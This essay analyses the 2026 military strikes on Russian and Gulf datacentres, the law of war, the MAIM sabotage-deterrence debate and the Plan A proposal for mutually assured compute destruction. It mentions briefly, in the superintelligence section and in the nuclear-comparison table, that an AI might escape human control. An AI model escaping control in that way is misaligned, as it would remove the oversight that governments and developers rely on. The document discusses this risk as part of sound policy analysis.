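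Some customers permanently lost data in the attacks. Yandex recovered 97.16% of the affected customer data and gave up on the remaining 2.84%, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*. Customers who had switched on Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. In the Gulf, customers lost whatever they had stored only in Bahrain or in the one Emirati zone, and Amazon has not said how much that was.

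Much less is certain about damage to AI chips. The 14 racks in the Gulf belonged to Amazon's general computing service, and nobody has published how many AI chips they held, if any. In Russia the important machines were Yandex's three supercomputers, two in Sasovo and one in Vladimir, which it uses to train its language models. Within days of the strikes, UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* relayed a report that all three might be out of service. On 26 October Yandex said that none had been damaged and that it was already installing them at new sites. Yandex has an interest in reassuring its customers, but no evidence contradicting its statement has appeared.

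The three supercomputers contain Nvidia A100s, which Russia cannot easily replace under sanctions. The fastest ranked 19th in the world in 2021 and 101st in June 2026, according to CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026). The three machines have a combined peak speed of about 70 petaflops (70,000 trillion operations per second, in high-precision arithmetic), which implies that they contain roughly 3,600 A100s, equivalent to about 1,100 H100s. Colossus 2 has about 1,300 times as much compute.

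The October strikes interrupted Yandex's AI training for at least some weeks, since the company has given no date for restarting the supercomputers. There is less evidence of a lasting setback. Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026) takes its title from a claim made on 22 October, four days before Yandex said the machines had survived. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, also written before that statement, predicted further delay to Russian AI but minimal effect on the global race, because Russia was already years behind. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (November 2026) seems about right in describing the strikes as one more difficulty for an industry that was already short of chips and electricity.

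The strikes may have reduced the Gulf's AI capacity more by frightening investors than by breaking equipment. The Emirates are revising their plans for a giant AI campus. More than a year after OpenAI announced that it would take a fifth of the campus, nobody has signed a lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. Some of this delay may have had other causes. But Iran can go on discouraging investment just by making threats. It made another on 30 November, when the head of its security council threatened American AI datacentres under construction in the region if the war resumed, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East*.

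### Why datacentres are exposed

The Council on Foreign Relations gives three reasons: datacentres are large, they stay where they are, and their systems depend on one another.

An ordinary datacentre covers about 100,000 square feet. Yandex's Kaluga campus covers 1.4 million, and the original plan for Stargate UAE was a campus of ten square miles. Yandex took its datacentres off its own online maps after the strikes, but that hides little from anyone with satellite pictures. A datacentre also can't be moved to another country when a threat appears, as bombers can, because it has to stay near its power supply and cables.

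The third reason matters most for AI. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a site that draws a gigawatt has to remove a gigawatt of heat continuously. If either power or cooling fails, the operator has to shut down even undamaged chips. A small amount of damage can therefore close a large building, though the chips inside may still work, as they apparently did at Sasovo and Vladimir.

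Insurers have noticed. Egypt Independent reports that premiums are climbing steeply and that some insurers will not take on certain risks at all.

### What protection costs and achieves

Air defence helps, but it has to succeed nearly every time. Russia's defence ministry said it shot down 479 Ukrainian drones over 16 regions on the night of the Vladimir strike. Even if that is true, enough got through to stop the site operating. A private operator usually needs official permission to shoot down or jam a drone, so it depends on the state, which also has airfields, refineries and cities to defend.

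Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* that operators can put screens around exposed equipment, hang nets, and install radar and cameras to give some warning. These measures are fairly cheap and might limit the damage from a small drone, but they would do little against missiles. An insurance executive told CNN that datacentres are in effect giant warehouses full of very expensive equipment, and that owners cannot do much to harden them against bombs.

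Burying a datacentre protects it better but costs more, and the Emirates are considering it. An underground datacentre would still need outside power and somewhere to release its heat, so burial would probably do more to protect the chips than to keep the service running.

Backups have worked best so far, and they cost little compared with the buildings. On 23 September a Russian attack destroyed the Kyiv datacentre of MiroHost, a Ukrainian hosting company. Stokel-Walker reports that only about one customer in twenty was affected, because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. But the backup has to be somewhere else. The founder of a Russian dating app with 8,000 users had kept his in Yandex's cloud, and when the cloud went down he could not reach the backup either.

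Keeping backups abroad is harder for Russian companies because Russian law requires much of their data to stay in the country, though some are considering Kazakhstan and Belarus. Spare capacity at home is also limited, with only about 50 megawatts unused in Moscow's datacentres, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions*. The attacks led President Putin to order private datacentres to set aside 10% of their capacity, which they must hand over within 24 hours if the government asks for it. The order is a simple example of a host state's power over the compute on its territory.

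Duplicating computing power costs far more than duplicating data. An idle duplicate of Colossus 2 would cost more than $36 billion. Dispersal is also difficult because small sites cannot replace the large clusters that train advanced models, as Mint points out. A developer could divide its training among several big sites with fast links between them, which would make each one less critical, but it would then need power, permits and guards at all of them.

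### Thieves and insiders

None of these measures would stop a person with a staff pass. Industry standards cover intruders, and those precautions are useful even in wartime. On 18 October somebody apparently tried to burn down a datacentre in Vilnius, and Lithuania's prime minister blamed Russia. But the standards are not designed to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model's weights. In IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, Grunewald and Brass Gershovich, who drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, found no security standard written specifically for AI datacentres. They expect companies to spend too little on security, because a company bears only part of the harm from a theft that damages national security.

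The weights are easier to guard than ideas. A researcher can memorise an algorithm, but the weights take up terabytes, so nobody can memorise them and copying them out takes time. If a site limits unexplained outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, a 2-terabyte file needs more than 18 days to leave, which gives the defenders a fair chance of noticing.

IAPS also warns of sabotage through the supply chain, in which an adversary tampers with equipment before the operator installs it. Unlike a drone strike, such sabotage could be hard to tell from an ordinary fault. The remedy is to buy sensitive parts from trusted countries, which costs more and takes years.

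### Harm to people nearby

The strikes have injured people as well as disrupting services. A Russian regional governor reported that Ukraine's attacks around the time of the Kaluga strike injured nine people. In Vladimir, damage to electrical substations cut power to parts of the city, and crews had to restore heating and water.

Much less is known about pollution. Datacentres store generator fuel and backup batteries, which give off toxic smoke when they burn, and water from firefighting can carry the residue into drains and soil. The sites are often in populated areas, but CEOBS, a group that studies the environmental effects of war, found that coverage of the attacks focused on lost services and included almost nothing about what people nearby might be breathing. Nobody seems to have published systematic measurements from any of the sites attacked in 2026, so the size of the health risk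 is unknown.

### When the law of war allows an attack

The law of war allows attacks only on military objectives. A datacentre becomes one if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. This definition comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Iran never ratified the protocol, but most lawyers regard the rule as binding on everyone.

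A site that serves both civilians and the military can be a lawful target. In mitk.am's *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր Ռուսաստանի* (2026), Kubo Mačák, an expert on the law of war, gives the examples of a datacentre that stores military intelligence or runs military AI tools. It is hard to know which datacentres do such work. American forces use commercial cloud services, and Asia Times' *What Iran's Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war* (2026) notes that when they use Anthropic's model Claude, it usually runs on a secure Amazon cloud. But the legal test applies to a particular building, not to the company that owns it, and Amazon's contracts with the Pentagon don't show that its servers in Bahrain did military work.

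The second condition is hard to apply when the armed forces have a copy of their data in another country, because destroying one building may then gain the attacker very little. *Clouds of war*, a paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, says that attackers must assess the advantage without regard to such backups. That reading makes attacks easier to justify. A commander could reasonably object that the advantage isn't definite if the enemy can switch to other servers.

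Even if a target meets both conditions, the attacker must take feasible precautions and must call off the attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers disagree about whether losing access to a bank account counts as such harm, though losing heating in October presumably does. Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, thinks the strikes on Russian datacentres probably broke the law. Retaliation does not legally justify attacking a civilian site, so Ukraine would need to show that Yandex's datacentres helped the Russian military.

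Defending states must also do what they can to protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks. An obvious way is to keep military work out of the datacentres that banks and hospitals rely on.

A frontier training cluster would be a difficult case because it might not be supporting any army when attacked. The attacker would have to justify the attack by the cluster's purpose, meaning its intended future use, and an AI model can have many uses. In peacetime, the attacker would first have to justify using force at all.

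### From cloud sites to frontier training sites

Yandex's datacentres ran its services and also did some model training. Yandex has a system that moves servers to training at night, when fewer people use its services. But the Kaluga datacentre, the largest in Russia according to Tom's Hardware (*Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*), draws 63 megawatts, about a twentieth of what Colossus 2 can draw.

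The losses that hurt most in 2026 would matter less at a training site, because it has no customers to cut off and its owner can keep copies of the weights elsewhere. Damage to part of the cluster might halt a training run, but developers save their progress regularly and can resume from the last copy. They could not quickly replace a hundred thousand chips, however, or make up the months of training those chips would have done.

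The 2026 attacks suggest, but only weakly, that chips survive better than buildings. Amazon lost 14 racks, which would draw about a thousandth as much power as Colossus 2 if each drew 100 kilowatts, as an AI rack might. A government that hoped to deter a rival's AI project by threatening sabotage would have to threaten more damage than that. But Iran and Ukraine attacked mostly with drones and had many other targets. The United States or China could use far heavier weapons and strike again a week later.

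Chips that survive an attack are also less useful to the owner of a frontier site than to the owner of a smaller one. Yandex moved about 3,600 chips to other buildings within three weeks, but moving a million chips would require another gigawatt of power and cooling, which hardly anyone has spare. Even if every chip still worked, closing a frontier site could therefore keep its chips out of use for a long time, until the owner repaired the power and cooling or built a new site.

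The largest American and Chinese training sites are also deep inside their own countries. Vogt and Kollars of the US Naval War College argue in an article for the Modern War Institute that this location protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. Much of the protection comes from fear of what would follow an attack on a superpower's soil rather than from the sites' own defences. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) reports that drone scares have already shown how poor American countermeasures are, and that national security agencies have little spare capacity to replace what they might lose in a war.

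## Deterring a rival's AI project by threatening to sabotage it

Iran and Ukraine attacked datacentres during wars. A government might also attack one in peacetime, to stop a rival from building an AI system powerful enough to dominate it. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argued that the great powers were already close to deterring each other from seeking AI dominance, because each could sabotage the others' AI projects. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It needs no treaty, because large datacentres are already vulnerable to attack.

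Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang offered MAIM as both a prediction and a policy. They expected states to threaten sabotage even without the policy, and they wanted governments to make the threats clearer and the attacks more limited. The policy could be bad even if the prediction is right. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja replied to critics of both the prediction and the policy in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

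### Denial and punishment

Deterring a rival means making an action less attractive to it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from a research institute that wants to halt frontier AI development, distinguishes two ways of doing this. In deterrence by denial, the rival expects the action to fail, for instance because an ally has been armed well enough to defeat an invasion. In deterrence by punishment, the rival expects to end up worse off even if the action succeeds, for instance because of economic sanctions.

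Sabotaging an AI project is denial, because the rival loses only the project. It becomes punishment if the attacker also hits targets unrelated to AI.

Threatening to make a project fail is a weak deterrent when the prize is enormous. Suppose a government values AI dominance at 100 units, the project costs 5, and sabotage has a 90% chance of stopping it. Racing is still worth 5 units on average (a 10% chance of 100, minus the cost). Sabotage would have to work more than 95% of the time to make racing a losing choice on average. A further punishment that removed 10 units of value would also be enough, but punishing a nuclear power risks war. Less reliable sabotage might deter a cautious government, since it may dislike a high chance of wasting a huge investment.

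### Would a rival's superintelligence threaten survival?

Superintelligence is AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state with sole access to it could invent weapons far faster than anyone else, perhaps including some that defeat other countries' nuclear forces. Its rivals could not rely on a promise to use this power peacefully. If the state lost control of the AI, its rivals and allies would also be in danger.

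Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that one country would get so far ahead. They estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025 and thought it could probably steal an American model. Nuclear weapons would also be hard to neutralise. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) that a state can keep the computers that command its missiles off every outside network. Even a mostly successful attack might leave dozens of warheads.

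Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead in time can become a large lead in capability during an intelligence explosion. If AI research ran ten times as fast as today, a country six months behind would lack five years of progress at the current pace. They add that most frontier AI companies plan to automate AI research, and that governments cannot base their security on the hope that automation will have little effect.

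This gives governments good reason to worry, but MAIM requires leaders to be worried enough to risk a war before the AI exists. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that MAIM works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND Corporation essay, Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly saw a gradual competition in which applying AI mattered as much as having the best model. Mazarr himself expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly and in many small steps, so that no one gains complete dominance at any single moment.

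### Could rivals see it coming?

Anyone with satellite pictures can find a frontier datacentre, but it is much harder to know what the chips inside are doing. Hendrycks suggests that a rival should expect sabotage once it has thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human researchers. He thinks this stage would probably last months and that spies could detect it.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that chips and buildings are a poor guide to progress, which also depends on algorithms, model designs and how efficiently a developer uses data. Senior American officials said that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised them in January 2025, although the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years. A government might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service and sabotage it needlessly, or it might miss a new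 model design and fail to act in time. Because the consequences of the second mistake could be permanent, a frightened government would be tempted to attack on weak evidence. Its rival, knowing this, would have a reason to attack first.

Progress may also be too gradual for any clear red line. Suppose AI systems do half of a company's research this year, 70% next year and 90% the year after. No single step is clearly worth going to war over. Wildeford and Delaney call this the salami-slicing problem. MIRI adds that a red line set at fully automated research leaves very little time to react, because whoever crosses it may already be close to superintelligence.

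Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections an intelligence explosion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that a vague threat can deter. American generals have indicated that a cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response if it were destructive enough, without saying how destructive that is, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would know if the grid went down, so only the threatened response is vague in that case, whereas with AI the event that would trigger the response is vague too.

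Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought that states could demand them by threatening sabotage. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when the rival has crossed the line, but can get them only by credibly threatening to respond when it does. The state could instead threaten something else the rival values, which would be blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on spying in the meantime, since intelligence agencies need little reason to watch a rival's AI projects. *Against racing to AGI* still warns that, as with nuclear weapons, someone important may not know about the threat.

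### The escalation ladder and remote datacentres

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that states arrange their possible attacks as an escalation ladder, from mild to severe. Covert sabotage of a training run is low on the ladder, followed by open cyberattacks, physical attacks on datacentres, and finally wider hostilities. Starting with mild attacks gives the rival a chance to stop, shows it how seriously the attacker takes the matter, and lets the attacker learn whether mild measures are enough.

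They also advise governments to build AI datacentres far from cities, so that fewer people live beside a target and an attack on AI is less likely to grow into a general war. The distance would do little to protect the datacentres themselves. A strike on a desert site might kill nobody if the staff were warned first, but a missile strike on Colossus 2, in Memphis, could kill residents or cut off a hospital's power, and Americans would demand revenge.

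A government is more likely to carry out an attack that would do less harm to bystanders, so its rival has more reason to believe the threat. Delaney similarly suggests that anyone who favours MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity at AI developers. With weaker security, rivals could see what the developers were doing and could disrupt it with a cyberattack before they felt a need to use missiles.

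The advice to put datacentres far from cities is practical for training, which does not have to be near users, but less so for inference. A government that moved its best chips to the desert while its rival kept them in cities would also make itself easier to attack and get nothing in return. A missile strike on a datacentre in an American desert would still be an attack on American territory.

### How long would sabotage delay a project?

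MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a project down. Developers monitor training closely, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to a saved copy. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises about an AI race, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, but both projects kept advancing, only more slowly. The number of games was small, but the players were free to try almost anything.

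In a 2026 computer model of physical attacks on American and Chinese AI development, destroying 50% to 90% of a country's existing AI compute caused surprisingly little delay, because new chips arrive so fast. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and plans to double its stock every year. If a strike destroys 90 units but the 100 new units due that year still arrive, the country ends the year with 110 units instead of 200. The 200 new units due the next year bring it to 310 instead of 400, less than five months behind schedule.

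In the model, attacks on chip factories caused a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but they worked best early, when governments would have the least evidence that an attack was necessary. By the last year before superintelligence, the defender would already have most of the chips it needed. No attack begun in that year caused a delay of more than three years, even if the attacker also destroyed 90% of new compute every month. The defender could recover much of the lost time by giving 90% of its surviving chips to its leading developer. A serious attack would have to hit several dozen sites. Mazarr speaks of hundreds, and thinks neither country could hit them all without nuclear weapons.

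The model may underestimate these delays, because it assumes that the defender keeps building at the planned rate, whereas Iran's strikes seem to have frightened investors away from the Gulf. But it also suggests that the threat is hardly mutual. China would have to destroy far more sites than the United States would, and its armed forces are less able to reach them.

Hendrycks and Khoja, who wrote before this model appeared, stress that frontier datacentres are easy targets and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Their argument does not require sabotage to stop a project permanently, because they hope that MAIM would hold for some years, until states could move to a more stable arrangement with better verification. A delay of one to three years might be enough for that, but the two governments would have to negotiate the arrangement just after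 one had bombed the other.

Even a short delay to a rival's project could be valuable to a state that is behind. If the United States leads by six months, a one-year delay to its project would put China in front. That gives China a motive to attack, and it gives the United States a motive to hit China's datacentres in return. The model did not cover cyberattacks, which a state could repeat with less risk of war. Nobody knows how much delay they would cause.

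### Would either side hold back?

If the United States is ahead, MAIM restrains it only when China is willing to attack and the United States would rather slow down than fight. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would be willing. Governments now regard training an AI model as normal business and a missile strike on a datacentre as outrageous. The United States might also deter an attack, because the first Trump administration said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders could reasonably prefer some risk of American domination to a risk of nuclear war.

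The United States might not slow down either. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by having a rival destroy it. If so, the state may as well continue and hope its project survives. American politicians might also refuse to slow down because giving in to a Chinese threat would look weak.

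Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms follow strategic facts, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They regard a state that seeks total dominance as the aggressor, and sabotage against it as self-defence. They think threatening sabotage would help even against a state determined to race, because that state would spend money and time protecting its project. It might also choose safer methods if rivals directed their strongest threats at the riskiest ones, such as fully automated research.

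Delaney estimated the probability of three steps in the argument. He gave a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that, if so, it will attack effectively enough to cause at least six months' delay, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%. These are one researcher's guesses, but even putting each at 80% gives only 51%, so a policy that relied on MAIM would need a second plan.

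Even if MAIM worked, people could disagree about whether it is desirable. Delaney's answer depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely developers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much worse the future would be if the United States had to share it with China. The extra time might not make AI safer. *Against racing to AGI* raises the possibility that in a long standoff each side would build systems that strongly favour their own side and police its rivals, and that such systems would be more inclined to seek power.

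### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Under mutual assured destruction, neither nuclear power attacks because the other would survive long enough to destroy it in return. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make this deterrence work and find that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) lacks most of them.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | No agreed event |
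| Warning | Missiles are visible in flight | Dangerous progress may be hidden |
| Identifying the attacker | Usually clear | Often unclear |
| Ability to respond after being attacked | Very likely to survive | Unknown |
| Effect of the response | Almost certain devastation | Uncertain, and the rival can rebuild |
| Danger of losing control | Low, because the weapons are inert | AI might escape human control |
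| Shared understanding | Strong | Weak so far |

Hendrycks and Khoja consider much of this comparison irrelevant. They argue that a state sabotages an AI project because it fears the project, whether or not it has been attacked, so it does not need forces that can survive an attack. The victim does not have to know who was responsible either, since the prospect of anonymous sabotage can also discourage a project. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

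This reply deals with attribution and retaliation, but it concedes the difference that worries Mazarr most. Nuclear deterrence has kept the peace because a first strike is futile, while MAIM depends on first strikes being effective. MAIM therefore seems to have little crisis stability, the strategists' term for the degree to which neither side gains by striking first when tension is high. A state that expects sabotage has reason to rush to superintelligence before the attack, and a rival that fears such a rush has reason to attack early. Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

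Hendrycks and Khoja believe that the race for superintelligence creates these pressures and that MAIM would moderate them. They are probably right that two frightened governments would consider sabotage even if nobody had written about it. But Iran, which they used as a comparison, is a discouraging precedent. Five months after they made the comparison, the United States was at war with Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

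### A state that protects its datacentres and denies seeking dominance

Suppose the United States divides its largest training cluster among ten sites, puts some of them underground and tightens security at all ten. It says it only wants to protect the sites from drones and has no plan to dominate anyone, and China has to decide whether to believe this.

Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. They think hardening alone would not prove bad intentions, but that rivals would have ample confirmation of a state's hostility if it also rejected inspections and negotiations and carried on after mild sabotage. Mazarr, by contrast, wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure, and to exchange formal promises with China not to attack each other's AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing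 Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry to deter conflict.

Hardening datacentres has become a weaker sign of hostility since the attacks of 2026, because every owner now has an innocent reason to do it. Suppose China initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the United States is seeking dominance, and a 95% chance that it would harden its sites if it were. If an innocent United States would have hardened them only 20% of the time before the attacks, seeing it happen should have raised China's suspicion to 54%. If an innocent United States would now harden them 80% of the time, seeing it happen should raise China's suspicion only to 23%. These percentages are invented, but it is hard to choose plausible ones that don't show a fall.

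China would also be running out of time, because it may no longer be able to disable a site once it goes underground. If China waits for better evidence, it may be unable to act on it. Mild sabotage to signal concern would give the United States another reason to harden its sites.

Inspections would only partly solve this. If the US agreed to them, China might see that no intelligence explosion was under way, but it would still have no means of stopping one that began the following month. A US refusal would prove little, because the US could be refusing to keep inspectors from learning what to steal and where to strike.

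Which advice is better depends mostly on how quickly AI could make one country dominant. If it would take many years, Mazarr is right that a well-protected America is not an emergency for China, and both countries can be patient. If it could take months, Mazarr's approach leaves China with little more than a promise. Physical limits ease the dilemma somewhat. Underground sites still have to release their heat, and the United States could not build ten large sites overnight. China would probably notice the work before it was finished, leaving some time for talks.

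### What an agreement could add

Under MAIM, each government has to guess which projects the other will tolerate. An agreement could set the limit in advance and base it on something easier to check than the automation of research. MIRI recommends much earlier red lines, based on the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in datacentres. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that any deterrence regime will be temporary because hardware and algorithms keep improving. An agreement could at least provide for lowering its limits as hardware and algorithms improve.

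States could also agree to inspections as part of an exchange, so that neither side had to extract them by threats. Hendrycks and Khoja favour this, seeing verification as part of the stronger forms of MAIM and expecting the danger of sabotage to push reluctant states towards it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise concludes that a balance based on sabotage can be stable only if each side can see enough of the other's AI development and can disrupt it. It adds that states could deliberately increase both this visibility and the ability to disrupt.

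MAIM does not oblige a state to stay vulnerable. A state can disperse or bury its chips at any time, and its rival can only guess why. A treaty could forbid this, so that a state that started to do either would be violating the treaty, whatever reason it gave. The treaty could also have both countries move their chips away from cities at the same time, so that neither exposed itself alone. Mutually assured compute destruction would go furthest, because each side would agree to put its new compute where the other could destroy it.

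## Agreeing to place datacentres where the other side can destroy them

Rulers who did not trust each other used to exchange hostages. A king who promised peace would send his son to live at the other king's court, where the son might be killed if his father broke the promise. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied nuclear strategy, used this practice to explain how enemies can make credible promises to each other. A hostage doesn't have to be worth anything to the side that holds him, as long as he matters to the side that gave him up.

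Schelling saw nuclear deterrence as a modern exchange of hostages, with each superpower's people at the mercy of the other's missiles. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union wrote part of this into a treaty, agreeing to limit their missile defences and so leave their cities exposed. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew.

Under mutually assured compute destruction (MACD), datacentres would serve as hostages. The proposal is part of *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), a year-by-year scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. The group recommends Plan A but does not predict that governments will follow it.

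Datacentres would make better hostages than princes in one respect. Destroying a datacentre punishes its owner and also removes compute that the owner would need to win an AI race, whereas killing a prince punished his father but left the father's army intact. MACD could therefore do some good even if it failed to deter a breach.

### A deal that lets compute grow

Plan A begins in the late 2020s, when AI companies are close to automating AI research. An American president who fears an intelligence explosion asks China to agree to a joint limit, and China, which is losing the race, accepts. The two governments ban rapid intelligence explosions and make companies publish how they train their models. AI keeps improving, but superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In the mid-2030s the governments pause development once AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and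 use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Even with this slowdown, the economy would roughly double every year.

The deal would slow algorithmic progress much more than chip production. Kokotajlo gave two reasons for this in a July 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The first is that governments can destroy chips later but can't uninvent an algorithm. The second is that safer kinds of AI may be less efficient. If a safe design needs ten times as much compute as a dangerous one, a world with ten times as many chips would have enough compute to use it.

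The drawback is that chips would pile up for years while the deal held. If the deal collapsed, this compute overhang would make the next race much faster than the one the deal had stopped. MACD is meant to remove those chips.

### Finding and registering the chips

Before two governments can put their chips at risk, they have to know where the chips are. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, describes how they would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into datacentres that both sides could inspect.

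Astral Codex Ten says new chips are easy to control because so few companies can design or make them. The two governments would tell those companies to sell only to licensed customers and send inspectors to check. The United States already does something similar on its own, but under Plan A it would ask Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to share control of their most valuable companies with China. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, expects such countries to bargain hard over exemptions, security guarantees and profits. He is probably right that this would be one of the harder parts of the negotiation.

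Most existing chips are in large datacentres, which are difficult to hide, and sales records would lead inspectors to many of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The rest could supply a covert project, such as the one China hides under a hydroelectric power station in the plan's main example. The AI Futures Project says it gave this project about 500,000 H100-equivalents, a third of what Colossus 2 has today. But it expects the world to have about 200 million by the start of 2029, so the hidden project would have one four-hundredth of the total. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion.

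That estimate assumes that compute is the main limit on AI research. If progress needed only a few good ideas, 500,000 H100-equivalents might be plenty. Kokotajlo accepts this, but points out that the large open projects could then reach superintelligence in a few months, and everyone should be even more worried about them.

Smuggling is another obstacle. Washington can't find the chips smuggled into China, but the bigger problem is that Beijing may not know where they are either. If it doesn't, China couldn't prove that it had declared all its chips, even if it sincerely wanted a deal. Kokotajlo therefore favours either enforcing the American export controls properly or repealing them.

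The registered sites would need monitoring equipment. The AI Futures Project estimates that this equipment would cost a few billion dollars initially and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new datacentre. That is cheap, but Friedman notes that, by the project's own assessment, much of the equipment does not exist yet.

### American datacentres in Mongolia, Chinese ones in Canada

New American datacentres would go to Mongolia, which borders China, and new Chinese ones to Canada, which borders the United States. Each country's army could then reach the other's datacentres quickly.

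Kokotajlo contrasts this with the datacentres in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington. China could destroy those only by firing missiles at them, which could easily start a world war. In Mongolia, Chinese troops could walk in and take over the buildings. He assumes that the American staff would wreck the chips first to keep China from getting them, so the chips would be destroyed either way, but perhaps nobody would die. He admits that even this could lead to war.

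Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang advise building far from cities, but the datacentres would still be on American soil. Building in a third country avoids that, although it adds a third government to any crisis.

Each new chip would also need continue messages, which are signed permissions from the other side, to keep working. Kokotajlo recommends both methods, though he thinks either might be enough. Some of the people he consulted said the United States would never build its datacentres in Mongolia, while others thought politicians would distrust a technical switch that somebody might learn to cheat.

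Mongolia would need far more electricity. One reader told the AI Futures Project that the country's grid has a capacity of only about 2 gigawatts, and Colossus 2 alone can draw 1.2. The group replied that AI will need new power stations wherever it goes, so developers might as well build them in Mongolia. At Colossus 2's efficiency, 20 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of the compute projected in the plan for 2029, would draw about 17 gigawatts. Newer chips will be more efficient, but under the plan the world's compute also grows a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033.

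Distance from users is less of a problem. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel from California to Mongolia and back through optical fibre, and few people would notice that delay while waiting for a chatbot's answer.

It is harder to say why Mongolia or Canada would agree to host the datacentres. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, said she might well protest if she were a Canadian citizen. Kokotajlo answered that other countries would do just as well, and that hosts could ask for money, part-ownership of the datacentres or a way to see what went on inside them. Mongolia has almost no AI industry and might welcome some say over AI.

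By placing datacentres in Mongolia, the United States would give Mongolia, as well as China, the ability to shut down the newest American compute. Friedman complains that Plan A treats the host countries as convenient locations and overlooks their own interests. Kokotajlo does expect complicated negotiations over who would be able to destroy what, and he thinks they could well make the deal fail.

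The United States would also have to leave its datacentres undefended, because the arrangement depends on the other side being able to destroy them. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, suggests that the United States should have no military presence anywhere near the host country. That would be awkward to arrange for Mongolia and much more awkward for the Chinese sites in Canada, since Canada is an American ally.

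### Factories and robots

A country that lost its datacentres but kept its chip factories could replace them. In the computer model of attacks on AI development described earlier, hitting the factories caused a peak delay nearly ten times as long as hitting the chips. Robots would make rebuilding quicker in Plan A, because by the 2030s they could build new factories as well as new datacentres.

Under the plan, the United States and China would therefore each put chip factories and robots in special economic zones that the other could also destroy. In peacetime, the zones would also let each country monitor the other's growth and check that nobody was building dangerous weapons with the new technology.

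Forethought points out that these zones would soon contain most of the physical economy. An economy that doubles every year for five years ends up 32 times its original size, so 97% of it is new. If nearly all the new part is in the zones, destroying them would wipe out nearly all of that growth. The threat of such a loss should frighten any government that is thinking of cheating, but also the government that would have to carry it out.

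### Chips kept out of reach

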